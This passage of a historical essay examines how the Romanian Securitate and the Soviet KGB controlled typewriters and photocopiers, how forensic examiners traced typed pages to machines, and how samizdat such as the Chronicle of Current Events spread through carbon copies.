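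The Bugans' files show how much work the Securitate could put into watching one family. Carmen Bugan writes in *Secret Police Records and The Language of Memory* that she received 1,500 pages on her father, Ion, in 2010 and the rest, some 3,000 pages on her mother, Mioara, in 2013. Officers had keys to the house and told the family not to draw the kitchen curtains. Censors copied out or paraphrased the letters between Ion and his family, and kept some of them. A school friend reported on Carmen's feelings about her father. When Mioara was in hospital, the Securitate placed a woman who claimed to have a sick child next to her and scripted the woman's opening question. An officer with a fake German accent visited Mioara and claimed to work for Amnesty International, hoping she would talk about her husband to a foreigner, which would have been enough to jail her. In 1988 the microphones in the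 house recorded someone trying a door at 1.32 in the morning. Carmen believes this was an officer who had come to replace them.

Most of this happened after Ion was arrested and the leaflets had stopped. The authorities also made the couple divorce in 1985, and in Carmen's last years at school, classmates and a teacher called her and her sister the criminal's daughters. Anyone in the village could see what had happened to the family of a man who typed leaflets, and the Securitate may have cared more about the effect on the village than about anything the microphones picked up.

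The Securitate also preferred to present political cases as ordinary crimes. Its officers had orders to hide their own role and to bring openly political charges only when they had no alternative. Ratiu (2026), in *Cenzurat*, quotes Tudor Postelnicu, who headed the Securitate, as advising officers to find such people to be petty thieves and to act through the militia. Interrogators had already tried something similar on Ion Bugan after his escape attempt in 1965, when they tortured him to make him admit a part in stealing money from his own repair shop. After he protested with placards in the middle of the capital in 1983, it would have been difficult to pretend that he was a thief.

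Gheorghe Ursu criticised the regime in his diary. The authorities first investigated him under article 166, as they had Bugan, but did not arrest him on that charge. In 1985 they arrested him for illegal dealings in foreign currency, and he died two months later. According to NDTV's *Romania* (2016), Romanian prosecutors alleged that interrogators and other prisoners had beaten him repeatedly on the Securitate's orders. The currency charge still affected how a court saw Ursu in January 2020, when a Bucharest judge held that Securitate agents could not be blamed for his death because, in her view, he did not count as a dissident. RFE/RL reported that the ruling infuriated his son.

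Such cases make it very hard to count the people the regime punished for their writing. Those it formally convicted of political crimes were only a small share of its victims in the 1970s and 1980s.

### What registration added

The police held a typing sample from each registered typewriter and could compare it with a leaflet, which could expose someone who had used a registered machine. This was little use against someone with an unregistered typewriter, and people who planned to type leaflets had the strongest reason not to register. The Securitate supplied the searches or informers needed to find hidden typewriters, and the information about people's opinions needed to decide whom to refuse a permit. Ion Bugan was unusually determined, but the register would not have led the police to him without his Securitate file.

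Registration helped the Securitate in other ways. It gave officers a lawful reason to visit a home and ask about a typewriter. It also made owning an unregistered machine an ordinary offence, so a police force that preferred not to bring political charges could use that offence to arrest people for their opinions. There is little evidence that officers did this, and the Bartha story is poor support because the magazine did not claim that she had any political opinions.

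It is harder to tell whether registration deterred people. The best argument that it did is the scarcity of samizdat in Romania, but other police measures could also explain that. Romania may also have had more opposition than the record of political trials suggests, because the Securitate disposed of thousands of cases through sham trials for ordinary crimes. Some leaflets and the people who wrote them are probably recorded only in files about theft or currency offences, so samizdat may have been less scarce than it appears.

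Registration probably deterred insulting letters to officials, one of the problems the 1950 decree was supposed to solve, more than it deterred leaflets. A person who was angry about a shortage and wanted to send such a letter usually had one typewriter at most, and if he had registered it, he knew that the police had a sample of its type. He could write by hand instead, but his handwriting could be recognised. Leaflet writers such as the Bugans were prepared to buy a second machine, bury it and drive across the country at night. The register made their work slower and more dangerous, but it did not stop them.

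A registry could therefore have had some effect without a secret police, because ordinary police can compare a letter with a file of samples, and many people would not risk being identified. But without informers and surveillance, it would have mostly burdened owners who had no intention of breaking the law, and the people the government feared most could have avoided it by not declaring a second machine. The Romanian state could make registration more effective because it was already watching a quarter of a million people. It added 45,000 new cases in 1989, well above the decade's average of about 25,000 a year, although the increase may reflect the regime's growing fear as much as any growth in dissent.

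Romania's typewriter controls ended with the regime. The country had no body that could review them and decide that they had not worked, as English MPs could do every few years with the Licensing Act. Ion Bugan was released in an amnesty in 1988, and he and his family applied to leave for the United States. Officials kept them waiting eleven months for passports. They reached Michigan on 17 November 1989, about five weeks before the revolution in which Ceausescu was overthrown and shot.

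## Tracing a typed page to its machine

Romanian police took type samples because a used typewriter marks every page in a way an expert can recognise. In an 1891 Arthur Conan Doyle story quoted in *A History of Forgery*, Sherlock Holmes says that no two typewriters write exactly alike "unless they are quite new", since some letters wear more than others.

### From a typeface to one machine

Examiners started with features that many machines share, such as the spacing and shape of the letters. Most typewriters put either ten letters to the inch (pica) or twelve (elite), according to *The Questioned Typewritten Document* (Moore, 1959), a guide for American lawyers. Manufacturers changed the shape of their letters from time to time. With a file of dated samples, an examiner could work out the likely model and roughly when the machine was made.

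A typeface can also expose a forgery if it is newer than the date on the page. The type designer behind LettError recalled in a September 2025 newsletter that a researcher had asked him to look at scans of typewritten letters supposedly exchanged by two KGB departments between 1982 and 1990. He recognised the typeface as Trixie, which he had designed in 1991.

Moryan notes in *Cause of Typewriter Printwheel Damage Observed in the Questioned Document* that many brands bought their type from the same suppliers, so a typeface does not always reveal the make. Identifying the typeface, the first step, therefore gave the examiner a group of possible machines.

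To identify one machine within the group, examiners looked for defects. On most typewriters each letter sat on its own metal bar. If the bar was out of adjustment, the letter printed a little too high or too far to one side. If the type was twisted, one edge of the letter came out darker, and type could also be chipped. A few of these flaws came from the factory, but EBSCO's *Typewriter analysis* explains that most came from wear, which affects different letters, and even different parts of one letter, unequally. Unlike the tracking dots that some colour printers later put on their pages, these marks were accidental.

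Van Stappen's *Laboratory Analysis of Suspect Documents*, a secret article for CIA officers, claimed that examiners could identify a used typewriter "with certainty". He had reason to sound confident, since he was urging colleagues to send the laboratory more documents, but his cases are impressive. In one, an agent in Europe had for twelve years supplied reports from what seemed to be a network of informants behind the Iron Curtain. After someone noticed a wrong postal mark on an envelope, the laboratory examined all 300 or so reports and found that they came from eight typewriters. Some reports from places far apart had been typed on the same machine on the same day, and the agent had typed his own letters on the informants' supposed typewriters.

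In another case, a well-known pro-American politician handed over a typed letter as proof that Communists were trying to win him over. The laboratory traced it to a 1927 Underwood, rebuilt after 1940, that the politician had used earlier to address an envelope to the Americans. The paper was sold only in Australia and New Zealand. He confessed to the forgery.

### From the machine to the typist

Finding the machine did not identify the typist. An Alabama court that Moore quotes compared typewriting to tyre tracks, because the marks would be the same whoever pressed the keys.

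Examiners could sometimes identify the typist as well as the machine by studying typing habits. Van Stappen reports that people who type with two fingers often hit the full stop hard enough to pierce the paper, and that many people strike the letters of their own names harder than others. He recommended making a suspect type the text a dozen times and comparing the results. Moore warned that identifying a typist took a large amount of typing known to be theirs, and that more was needed for more skilled typists.

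The ribbon and paper could also help. A different shade of ribbon might show that someone had added a line later. A rare paper might have only a few buyers, while cheap, common paper would reveal little more than the writer's general area. Czechoslovakia's State Security also looked for fingerprints and biological traces. *How to Identify an Anonymous Writer* describes one of its cases, in which someone had sent mocking verses to several employees of a state research institute. Officers kept the letter and its envelope in an impermeable wrapper so that the laboratory could test them.

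Investigators drew conclusions about the writer from the wording, but these could be wrong. In November 1969, leaflets signed by a party called "Free Russia" appeared in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Tracking down writers of anonymous letters and leaflets, 1957-74*, by the former KGB archivist Mitrokhin (2007), officers collected 60 copies and concluded that someone aged about 17 to 20 had typed them on a foreign portable. The two men who had drafted the text were several years older, born in 1945 and 1946.

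### Samples from a whole country

In the CIA's cases the laboratory usually had a suspect, or at least some related papers. Finding an unknown typist in a whole country is much harder. The police need a sample from every machine before anyone misuses it, a filing system they can search by type and defect, and trained examiners. Van Stappen considered even the best experts "professionally impotent" without their files and equipment, and he thought field offices could not do the work reliably. In the case of the invented informants, an officer who thought he could teach himself the technique delayed the discovery by at least two years.

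The samples also go out of date, because a typewriter's work changes as it wears. Moore therefore advised lawyers to find typing from about the same date as the disputed page. For an old document, a dated sample was usually more useful than the typewriter itself. This gives a practical reason for Romania's rule that owners bring their machines back once or twice a year, although the visits also reminded them that the police were watching.

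Comparing the samples would have been harder than collecting them, because it takes more skill. If a registry covered 400,000 machines and each visit took ten minutes, collection would take about 33 full-time officers a year. If 8,000 of the samples had the right type and spacing, and an examiner spent five minutes on each, checking one leaflet against them would take one examiner about 17 weeks, unless the files were also sorted by defect.

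In Romania the Securitate had a special unit for writings, known as "S". In the Czechoslovak cases, the service used whatever samples it already had. When officers suspected a former colleague of writing an anonymous letter to State Security, they took a sample of his handwriting from an informer's file he had once kept. None of these cases involved tracing a typewriter through a national collection.

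### Why a match was only a lead

Even a perfect registry would have produced false matches. Suppose the police hold samples from 400,000 typewriters and find a leaflet whose type and spacing occur in one machine in 50. That leaves 8,000 machines. The leaflet also shows a tilted *e*, a chipped *r* and a low *t*, each of which occurs in one machine in 20. If the three defects are independent, one machine in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) has all three, so the police should expect about one innocent machine among the 8,000 to match by chance.

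One innocent match is only the average. There is about a 37 per cent chance that no innocent machine matches and a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. A search is equally likely to find exactly one match whether or not the leaflet writer's machine is in the registry. If it is there, the chance that no innocent machine also matches is about 37 per cent, and if it is missing, the chance that exactly one innocent machine matches is also about 37 per cent. A single match is therefore no evidence of whether the writer had registered the machine. If the police thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance that he had, there is still only a 30 per cent chance that they have found the right typewriter.

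These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Two more independent defects, each found in one machine in 20, would reduce the expected number of innocent matches from 1 to 0.0025. But the defects may not be independent, since a heavily used machine is likely to have several worn letters. If one machine in 20 had the first defect, one in five of those also had the second, and one in five of the machines with both also had the third, about 16 innocent machines would match.

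The same evidence is much stronger against someone the police already suspect. If they have 100 suspects with a typewriter each, the chance that any innocent suspect's machine matches the leaflet by accident is about one in 4,000. Court cases usually involved people already under suspicion. In the Leopold and Loeb murder case of 1924, examiners matched the ransom note to Leopold's own typewriter. In the case of Alger Hiss, an American official accused of passing documents to the Soviet Union, Moore calls the identification of the typewriter conclusive. Hiss's lawyers later argued that someone could have built a machine to imitate his, but the court denied him a new trial in 1952.

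### How many authors the KGB found

The best surviving figures come from the KGB's reports to the Soviet leadership. The reports were top secret, so they were not written as public propaganda, but in them the KGB was reporting on its own success.

In 1967 the KGB recorded 11,856 leaflets and other anonymous anti-Soviet documents and identified 1,198 authors, but it did not say how many it had failed to find (KGB 1968). For 1975, *On the Results of Search for Authors of Anti-Soviet Anonymous Documents* (KGB 1976) reported 10,206 documents by 1,629 authors, of whom the KGB had identified 1,277, or 78 per cent. For 1987, the KGB (1988) reported identifying 1,312 of the 1,663 people involved, or 79 per cent.

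These rates are probably too high. Nobody can count unidentified authors directly, so the KGB must have estimated how many people wrote the unsolved documents. The 1975 figures are also inconsistent. Near the end of the same report, the KGB said it had issued warrants for 964 people who had distributed more than 14,000 documents in 1975, although it had put the year's total at 10,206. The translation may be wrong, or the second count may include older cases. If all 964 were additional authors the KGB had not yet found, its success rate would fall to 57 per cent.

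In 1975, the identified authors accounted for 94 per cent of the anonymous letters but only half of the leaflets. A letter usually came with an envelope and a postmark, and its writer often had a personal grievance that pointed to a particular workplace or office. A leaflet left on a staircase gave officers far fewer clues. Romania's register was probably also less effective against leaflets than against letters.

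The reports do not separate typed documents from handwritten ones, and the 1987 figures include graffiti, so they do not show how many authors the KGB found through their typewriters. The KGB could also find authors through its agents. It recruited 24,952 of them in 1967, which it described as 15 per cent of its network, implying a total of about 166,000.

Most of the people the KGB identified did not go to prison. Of the 1,277 authors in 1975, it brought criminal charges against 76 and dealt with 715 through "prophylactics", its term for warnings and similar measures. One author, a naval captain who taught at a military academy, had written to the Central Committee in the name of the workers. He lost his party membership and his commission.

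### Did Soviet typewriters have samples on file?

Romania collected type samples from typewriters. The evidence for a national Soviet collection is much weaker, although a common story says that offices had to deposit a sample from every typewriter with the KGB, and that shops had to do the same before selling one. The KGB's reports for 1967, 1975 and 1987 do not mention a national collection, but this proves little because the reports were mainly about results.

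The Sverdlovsk leaflets are a better test. When more appeared in April 1970, officers could tell that they came from the same machine as the leaflets from the previous November. Identical leaflets appeared in the city of Serov on 1 May. But according to Mitrokhin, the KGB narrowed its suspects to 176 students and then learned from local people that one of them had belonged to the group. If a national collection existed, it does not seem to have led the KGB to the typewriter.

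The part of the story about offices is still plausible. Soviet workplaces had a First Department, which could easily have typed out a page on each machine and kept it or sent it to the KGB. Some may have done so without any national rule. The part about shops makes less sense, because a sample from a new typewriter would show the model and perhaps a factory flaw, but not the defects that develop with use. A record of the buyer's name would have been more useful. People retelling the story may also have attributed the Romanian rule to the Soviet Union.

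### How typists avoided identification

The simplest way to avoid being traced through a collection of samples was to use a machine that was not in it, as the Bugans did. But a hidden typewriter was evidence if the police found it, and neighbours might hear it at night. Borrowing an office typewriter avoided that danger, but if the police matched the page to the office, they could question everyone who had access to the machine.

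A typist could also keep the first sheet and distribute only the later carbon copies. Fine defects tend to blur on these, so examiners preferred originals. But the used carbon paper still carried the text, and a sheet that had lain underneath might too. Van Stappen's laboratory could recover writing from both, so a careful typist had to destroy them. Replacing the type might not disguise a machine, because owners rarely changed the numerals, which wore little, and the mismatch with the new letters could help to identify it.

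Writing by hand avoided the typewriter but gave investigators better evidence. Van Stappen thought it practically impossible for people to suppress all their writing habits. In 1960 and 1961 someone in Moscow sent handwritten anti-Soviet letters and caricatures to embassies and Soviet institutions, posting each batch in a different letter box at a different time of day. According to *The 'MRAKOBES' Case, 1960-61* (Mitrokhin, 2007), the KGB could still tell from the letters that the writer knew rare books and had a good command of musical and church vocabulary. One Czechoslovak writer avoided both typing and handwriting by cutting letters out of a magazine, but State Security could still test the sheet for fingerprints and bodily traces.

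State Security did much worse with a small anti-state message written on a wall of Prague's Municipal Court. Officers searched the site carefully and questioned witnesses, who had seen nothing, and then seem to have given up. Typewriter samples were no help in tracing documents made with printing equipment, photocopiers and templates. In its report for 1975, the KGB noted that the number of such anonymous documents was still growing in Moscow, Leningrad, Riga and other Soviet cities.

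## Locked photocopiers in Soviet workplaces

Soviet authorities could control photocopiers more easily than Romanian police could control typewriters, because the state owned nearly all the photocopiers. The authorities did not have to register or search for machines in private homes. The state also employed both the people who wanted copies and the clerks who made them, and it could decide who entered the copying room.

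Locking photocopiers takes fewer police than controlling who can have them, but it depends on the people who hold the keys. In Soviet offices, they were ordinary employees, who might break the rules to meet a deadline, help a friend or copy something of their own.

### The First Department, Glavlit and the police

The First Departments existed to receive, register, copy and store secret papers, which other employees could get only through the department's staff. Offices could not mix secret papers with ordinary ones, and the state classified so much that even bakeries, dairies and sewing factories had such units, according to *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020). The state's list of secret subjects grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980, and the instructions for handling secrets grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987. The KGB had to approve nearly everyone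 who worked with secret papers, and it used these checks to keep out people whose loyalty it doubted.

Glavlit, the state censorship office, decided what could appear in print. It regularly issued lists of forbidden topics, and the 1987 list ran to 183 pages (Siddiqi 2023, *The materiality of secrets*). The lists were secret, so people who had never seen them often assumed that more was forbidden than really was. Administrators deciding whether to approve a photocopy probably did the same, which would have extended Glavlit's influence to copies that no censor saw.

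The interior ministry's police licensed photocopiers. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, before there were Soviet photocopiers, when institutions needed a police permit to acquire a duplicating machine. *Деятельность лицензионно-разрешительных органов в годы Великой Отечественной войны* (2019), a Russian history of police permits in those years, shows that the same officials were also responsible for guns, explosives, poisons and carrier pigeons. In January 1942 they had 8,164 institutions with duplicating machines registered, and they made 8,459 inspections that year, about one per institution. They also recruited informers in the places they licensed. Some of this work had little to do with politics, because criminals were stealing and forging ration cards. A system for licensing copying equipment therefore already existed when photocopiers arrived, though these figures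 do not show how closely the police watched photocopiers forty years later.

### How an employee got something copied

Practice varied between workplaces, but around 1980 an engineer who wanted a few pages copied could expect to start by filling in what Siddiqi calls a dizzying array of forms, to assure the First Department that the pages contained nothing secret. Someone in authority then looked over the text and signed a permission, which she took to the copying room. She usually could not work the machine herself. Soldatov and Borogan write in *The Red Web* (2015), a history of Russian information control, that in many factories and institutes a special employee ran the photocopier while the KGB kept watch.

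A worker who wanted to copy secret pages had to go through the First Department. The rules of 1948, which set the pattern for later decades, required registers of secret documents and a separate typing room. At the end of the day, typists had to hand in spoiled sheets and the backing sheets that protected the typewriter's roller. A copier operator could easily have kept a similar log for ordinary work, recording the number of pages in each job so that someone could check the paper used against the permissions. The evidence for such page counts is weaker than the evidence for forms and locks.

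Before national holidays, the First Department also covered and sealed each copier, fearing that someone might slip into the empty office and copy anti-Soviet material. Any sheet coming out of the machine would break the seal, which staff checked after the holiday. A broken seal could show that someone had used the copier, but not who. The seals did not stop a trusted employee from adding a page of his own to an approved job on a working day.

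### Vladimir Fridkin's machine

Vladimir Fridkin, a young physicist, built the first Soviet photocopier. He had graduated from Moscow State University with honours in 1952 but could not find a research post because he was Jewish and Stalin's anti-Semitic campaign was at its height. Friends of his father, who had died in the war, found him a place at a small institute for printing machinery.

According to Soldatov and Borogan's book, Vladimir Fridkin decided to build a copier after he went to the Lenin Library and read an article by Chester Carlson, the American inventor of dry photocopying. But in a 2015 interview, the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*, he said that he had known nothing of Carlson and had rediscovered the principle. He also called his machine the first of its kind in the world, although Carlson had made a copy in 1938.

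Fridkin used a high-current generator, sulphur crystals and a photographic enlarger, and one of his first successful copies was a picture of a square near the Kremlin. The institute's designers turned his equipment into a box more than three feet high. The minister responsible came to see it and ordered mass production at a factory in Chisinau, in Soviet Moldova. The state also set up a research institute for the technology in Vilnius and made Fridkin, then 24, its deputy head.

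In 1955 Fridkin moved to the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow and took the photocopier with him. The institute displayed new foreign journals each week, and anyone who wanted to work on an article at home had previously had to photograph the pages and develop the film. Now they could go to Fridkin's room and get a copy at once.

According to the book, a woman from the institute's KGB section, whom Fridkin liked and often had tea with, came to see him in 1957. She told him she had to take the photocopier away and destroy it because visitors might use it to copy prohibited material. In the interview, Fridkin said she worked in the special room responsible for secret work, which sounds like the First Department. He thought of asking the institute's director, who was his supervisor, to protect the machine, but decided the director was too busy. The machine went to the dump in pieces, except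 for a mirror-like plate that women at the institute rescued and hung in their lavatory.

The book's date is plausible because Fridkin recalled that he was still a graduate student at the time, and he defended his first thesis in 1958. He also said the woman was worried because Alexander Solzhenitsyn's manuscripts were circulating, but Solzhenitsyn was almost unknown until 1962, so Fridkin had probably mixed in a later reason. According to both accounts, the institute had no secret research of its own that the machine could endanger.

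The factory in Chisinau stopped making copiers a few years later. Soldatov and Borogan see the same fear of uncontrolled copying behind this, though they admit the machines were not very good. Fridkin blamed competition. American and British technology soon overtook his, and in the 1960s the government, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences bought Xerox machines from abroad. Part of the state had wanted to mass-produce copiers, while another part insisted on keeping them in locked rooms. The authorities did not suppress the science, however. Four years after he lost his machine, Fridkin reported on a meeting about the technology in an open physics journal (Fridkin 1961, *Symposium on physical fundamentals of the electrophotographic process*).

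### Getting past the clerks

In *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* (The Christian Science Monitor, September 1987), a reporter who worked at the newspaper *Moscow News* described its copying arrangements. The paper had six Xerox machines in a back office, out of sight, run by young clerks. Staff needed signed permission from the head of the office that put the paper together, who checked what they wanted to copy. The reporter got around this requirement several times by smiling sweetly. Her colleagues were known for getting into the locked office after hours to make copies for themselves.

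This was only one office, at a time when controls were already loosening, and staff at a newspaper that employed several foreigners may have felt safer than workers at a provincial factory. But the weakness she described must have been common. The clerks had to go on working with the colleagues they were supposed to refuse, and the administrator who read the texts also had to get the newspaper out. England's Stationers' Company had a similar problem when its officers sold the books they were meant to seize.

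The controls still seem to have stopped a great deal of copying. Soviet dissidents mostly reproduced forbidden texts on typewriters with carbon paper, a few copies at a time, which they would hardly have done if they could easily have used an office photocopier. Copiers were also scarce, so the locks were not the only obstacle. The KGB's report for 1975 had already shown that the controls were incomplete.

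### A bureaucracy that lived off secrecy

Siddiqi calls the First Departments and their paperwork a "parasitic bureaucracy" because they grew out of the main system of secrecy and would have had no purpose without it. In his view, the departments also came to focus more on controlling paper and rooms than on the information on the page.

In one case from September 1954, an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow found that two copies of a report on a missile guidance test were missing from his briefcase. He waited a week before telling the First Department, which waited another five days before telling the KGB. A commission then found that the report contained nothing secret, although it was stamped secret. The institute kept looking and extended the search to at least three other institutes, but never found the copies.

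In 1969 a group of engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which ordinary typists typed. The engineers did not know that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The First Department told them to write the whole report out again by hand so that its own typists could retype it. After the head of the organisation intervened, the department agreed instead to stamp the back of every page with a false statement that its typists had produced it.

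Soviet employees who wanted to copy a document had to fill in forms certifying that it was not secret, so even non-secret papers created work for the secrecy staff, known as First Departments. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, First Departments went on sealing copiers and printers but ignored the computers, because a computer neither used nor produced paper. In 1987, even an institute that designed copiers for civilian use and had only a small unit doing defence work had four separate units for guarding its secrets.

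It explains less well why the rules existed. The First Department sealed copiers at holidays because it feared leaflets, and the woman who took Fridkin's machine was worried about prohibited literature. Protecting state secrets would not have required either measure. Lezina's evidence supports this. The KGB ran informers in the workplaces where it vetted employees for access to secrets, and after 1962 the same officers often did both jobs. The First Departments were therefore part of a system of political control, even if many of their staff spent their days on pointless forms.

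The fear of spies also had some basis. According to TechRadar's *The CIA's most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier*, a repairman working for the CIA gained access to the Xerox machine in the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1963, in an operation that reportedly involved hiding a camera inside it. The CIA has never confirmed the story. Requiring signed permission to copy would not have protected against such a camera, which would have photographed approved documents too.

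The rules were probably so clumsy and lasted so long mainly because of officials' self-interest. A First Department official could get into serious trouble if a leaflet came from his office's copier, but he was unlikely to be punished if a chemist had to wait a week for an article.

### What restricted copying cost

The Soviet Union had far fewer copiers per head than Western countries, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Soldatov and Borogan write of a "few" imported machines at a time when photocopying was routine in the West. Poor Soviet manufacturing and the cost of imports would have limited the number even without the locks.

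The time lost to each request is hard to measure, but a hypothetical example shows how it could add up. If an institute had 500 researchers who each wanted one item copied a week, and the forms, review and waiting took 40 minutes of staff time per item, then 48 working weeks would bring 24,000 requests. These would take 16,000 hours, or the work of about eight full-time employees. Siddiqi cites the historian Mark Harrison, who compared the paperwork of Soviet secrecy to a tax on government business. A tax also discourages the activity it falls on, so the greater loss may have been the articles that researchers never asked to have copied.

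The KGB readily accepted similar drawbacks in telephone policy. For the 1980 Moscow Olympics, the engineer Gennady Kudryavtsev had set up 1,600 international channels that worked without an operator, and the KGB could intercept every call. Early the next year the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered him to cut them to 100. Soldatov and Borogan say the KGB had drafted the decision. Channels to the United States fell from 89 to six. Kudryavtsev later restored automatic calls for approved organisations by routing them through one exchange. In 1988, when the Politburo, the Party's highest body, was discussing a poor telephone link between a factory in Ivanovo and its Bulgarian partners, he asked Mikhail Gorbachev to cancel the restrictions altogether. Gorbachev asked what could be done for Ivanovo, and the larger question was put off again.

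Soviet officials faced the same choice over personal computers in the 1980s. Planners favoured large central machines with terminals, which kept computing in a few places that officials could supervise. In 1982 the American computer scientist Ed Fredkin came to Moscow and told the leadership of the Academy of Sciences that Soviet technology was falling behind. He said that computers more than doubled in performance for their cost every two years. He believed the country would benefit only if the authorities gave up their rigid control of information. The Academy's acting president, whom Fredkin considered a friend, slammed his briefcase shut and walked out.

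Fredkin had an ally in Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy who had bought an early Apple computer. Velikhov spent an hour with Yuri Andropov, who had recently left the KGB chairmanship for a senior Party post, and persuaded him to create a section of the Academy for information technology. Andropov was well briefed and did not dispute that the technology mattered, but neither he nor anyone else in the leadership thought ordinary citizens should have computers. Fredkin then arranged for the Academy to buy about sixty IBM machines, with Cyrillic characters added. He later said that this had broken the dam, but that overstates the effect of sixty computers in a country of some 270 million people.

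Computers were scarce partly because of domestic control, but American export rules also kept many of them out. Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reported that a broad range of desktop models were not cleared for sale to the Soviet bloc until 1989.

### The end of the seals

First Departments stopped sealing copiers in the late 1980s, during perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of economic and political reform. The government had begun to allow cooperatives, in effect small private firms, to run businesses such as cafés, but it was slower to let them into copying. A list of activities closed to cooperatives, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*, included making copying equipment and reproducing printed matter.

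Censorship of the press ended soon afterwards. Writing from Moscow in August 1991, Glushchenko (1991) reported in *Soviet press finds 'freedom' difficult* that its last elements had been abolished a little over a year earlier. This probably did more than complaints about wasted time to make the copier rules pointless, since there was little reason to stop people copying leaflets at the office when newspapers could print the same criticism. Computers and printers were also spreading through offices, which gave First Departments more machines to seal each year. Virtually all the mass-circulation newspapers, Glushchenko wrote, still had the backing of the Communist Party or some level of government.

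## Samizdat, magnitizdat and tamizdat

While First Departments guarded the office copiers, people copied forbidden texts at home. A typist stacked sheets of thin paper with carbon paper between them and hit the keys hard enough to mark every sheet. Anyone who received a copy could type more in the same way. In *Underground News in the USSR* (2017), the translator John Crowfoot describes appeals, articles and entire novels spreading this way, six copies at a time.

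Accounts differ on how many copies one typing gave. The singer Alexander Galich sang that the Erika, an East German typewriter, made four. Alexander Podrabinek, who had long experience of samizdat, said people regularly got six carbon copies from one, according to a note in *About* (2026), on a website that collects the samizdat journal A Chronicle of Current Events. Gateway to Russia's *Samizdat* gives five copies for a typewriter and three for a ballpoint pen, while *Songs to Seven Strings*, a history of Soviet guitar poetry, puts the limit with Soviet materials at ten. The number probably depended on what paper people could find and how faint a copy they would accept.

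Copies then passed among people who trusted one another, often for a night at a time. If a work was scarce, its owner might lend out the pages separately, or hold a reading party where guests passed the sheets along. Gateway to Russia published one woman's story of how a policeman stopped her father, who had a banned comic novel in his sports bag. The officer on duty read it all night, gave it back in the morning and advised her father to be more careful.

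### The arithmetic of retyping

If each typing yields five copies and readers retype a share *p* of them, each typing leads on average to 5*p* new typings. The number of typings grows with each round if *p* is above one in five and shrinks if *p* is below it. In the shrinking case, the text stops spreading after about 1/(1 − 5*p*) typings in total.

Near that threshold, small changes in *p* greatly affect how far a text spreads. If readers retype 10 copies in 100, the text dies out after two typings and ten copies. At 18 in 100 it reaches about 50 copies before dying out, and at 22 in 100 it keeps growing, though slowly. At 40 in 100 the typings double every round, and ten rounds after the first there are over 10,000 copies.

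Even a text that should spread on average could die out through bad luck. If each copy has a one in four chance of being retyped, a chain that starts from a single typing still has about a 55 per cent chance of ending. If six people each start a chain, the chance that all six end is only about 3 per cent. It therefore made sense to give the first copies to people who had already promised to retype them.

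Fear reduced *p*. According to the Wende Museum's *Samizdat and Surveillance*, the KGB distinguished between creating, producing, distributing and possessing samizdat. A reader who retyped a borrowed text moved from possession to production, so fear probably discouraged retyping more than reading. This suited the KGB, which could stop a text without frightening every reader, as long as the share of copies that people retyped stayed below the threshold.

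Slow typing had the same effect. At ten minutes a page, a 50-page text takes more than eight hours, too long for someone who had borrowed it for one night. Faint carbons made things worse. If the bottom two copies of five were too pale to type from, readers had to retype more than one in three of the others. Retyping restored legibility, since the new top copy was as sharp as the old one, but it added mistakes and sometimes cuts. Komaromi's *The Material Existence of Soviet Samizdat* (2004) mentions a translator, Natalia Trauberg, who removed passages of G. K. Chesterton that she found redundant. Some typed versions of Leon Uris's long novel *Exodus* kept only a fraction of it, and Jewish readers were apparently glad to have any of them.

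Nobody recorded how often readers retyped what they got, so it isn't possible to say which texts were above the threshold.

### The Chronicle of Current Events

The best-documented case is the Chronicle of Current Events, a bulletin of human rights abuses that the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya started in April 1968. It appeared every two to four months for most of the next fifteen years. The editors were anonymous and gave no address. According to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, they and their assistants typed one top copy and five carbons of each issue, and gave each of the six to a trusted person to retype. If each of those people had also made six copies, and each person who received one had done the same, there would have been 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 copies.

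Reports came in along the same route. Komaromi explained in an interview with Kristen Alfaro that readers who knew of an abuse told the person who had given them their copy, and that person passed the report back along the chain to the editors. A reader could contribute without knowing who the editors were. Reports could change on the way, so the editors checked what they could and asked readers to guard against errors. During its main investigation of the Chronicle, the KGB reportedly found only one incorrect fact in 27 issues. Komaromi takes this from Ludmilla Alexeyeva, who was a veteran of the dissident movement and not a neutral source. Accuracy also had a practical use, because Article 190-1, one of the two laws that prosecutors used against samizdat, covered "deliberately false" statements that defamed the Soviet order.

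On 11 June 1968, six weeks after the date on the first issue, the KGB sent the Central Committee a memorandum naming Gorbanevskaya, Pavel Litvinov and Pyotr Yakir as the people responsible for the journal. The memorandum, which appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016), attributes the identification to "operational information" rather than a comparison of typewriters. The KGB therefore already had the kind of information that Romania's typewriter register was meant to provide, but it still took fifteen years to close the journal because other people took over when it arrested an editor. It sent many editors to labour camps or psychiatric hospitals and encouraged others to emigrate.

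Before 1983, the KGB came closest to stopping the Chronicle with an investigation it called Case 24. In 1973 it searched homes, seized papers, made arrests and threatened to arrest anyone who took over as editor. Three issues that should have appeared around the end of 1972 and during 1973 came out only in May 1974, so readers got nothing new for about a year and a half. The Chronicle then ran for almost another nine years. The KGB seized issue 59 in 1980, when it was nearly ready, and in 1983 kept issue 65 from circulating. In November 1983 it arrested the last editor, Yury Shikhanovich, and this time nobody revived the journal.

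By then the Chronicle had become hard to copy. It had grown from 51 pages in 1972 to 182 in 1978, which took about thirty hours to type at ten minutes a page, or ten evenings of three hours each. It grew because more people were sending the editors reports, but readers were less likely to retype a longer issue in full. An issue dated July 1981 came out in Moscow only in February 1982.

Information about arrests and trials still got out. US and Canadian diplomats had helped carry typescripts of the Chronicle abroad, and Amnesty International published it in English. From 1978 Kronid Lyubarsky produced a fortnightly bulletin of Soviet news in Munich, where the KGB could not raid his office. Inside the Soviet Union, a separate Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania ran from 1971 to 1989.

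### Tape recorders

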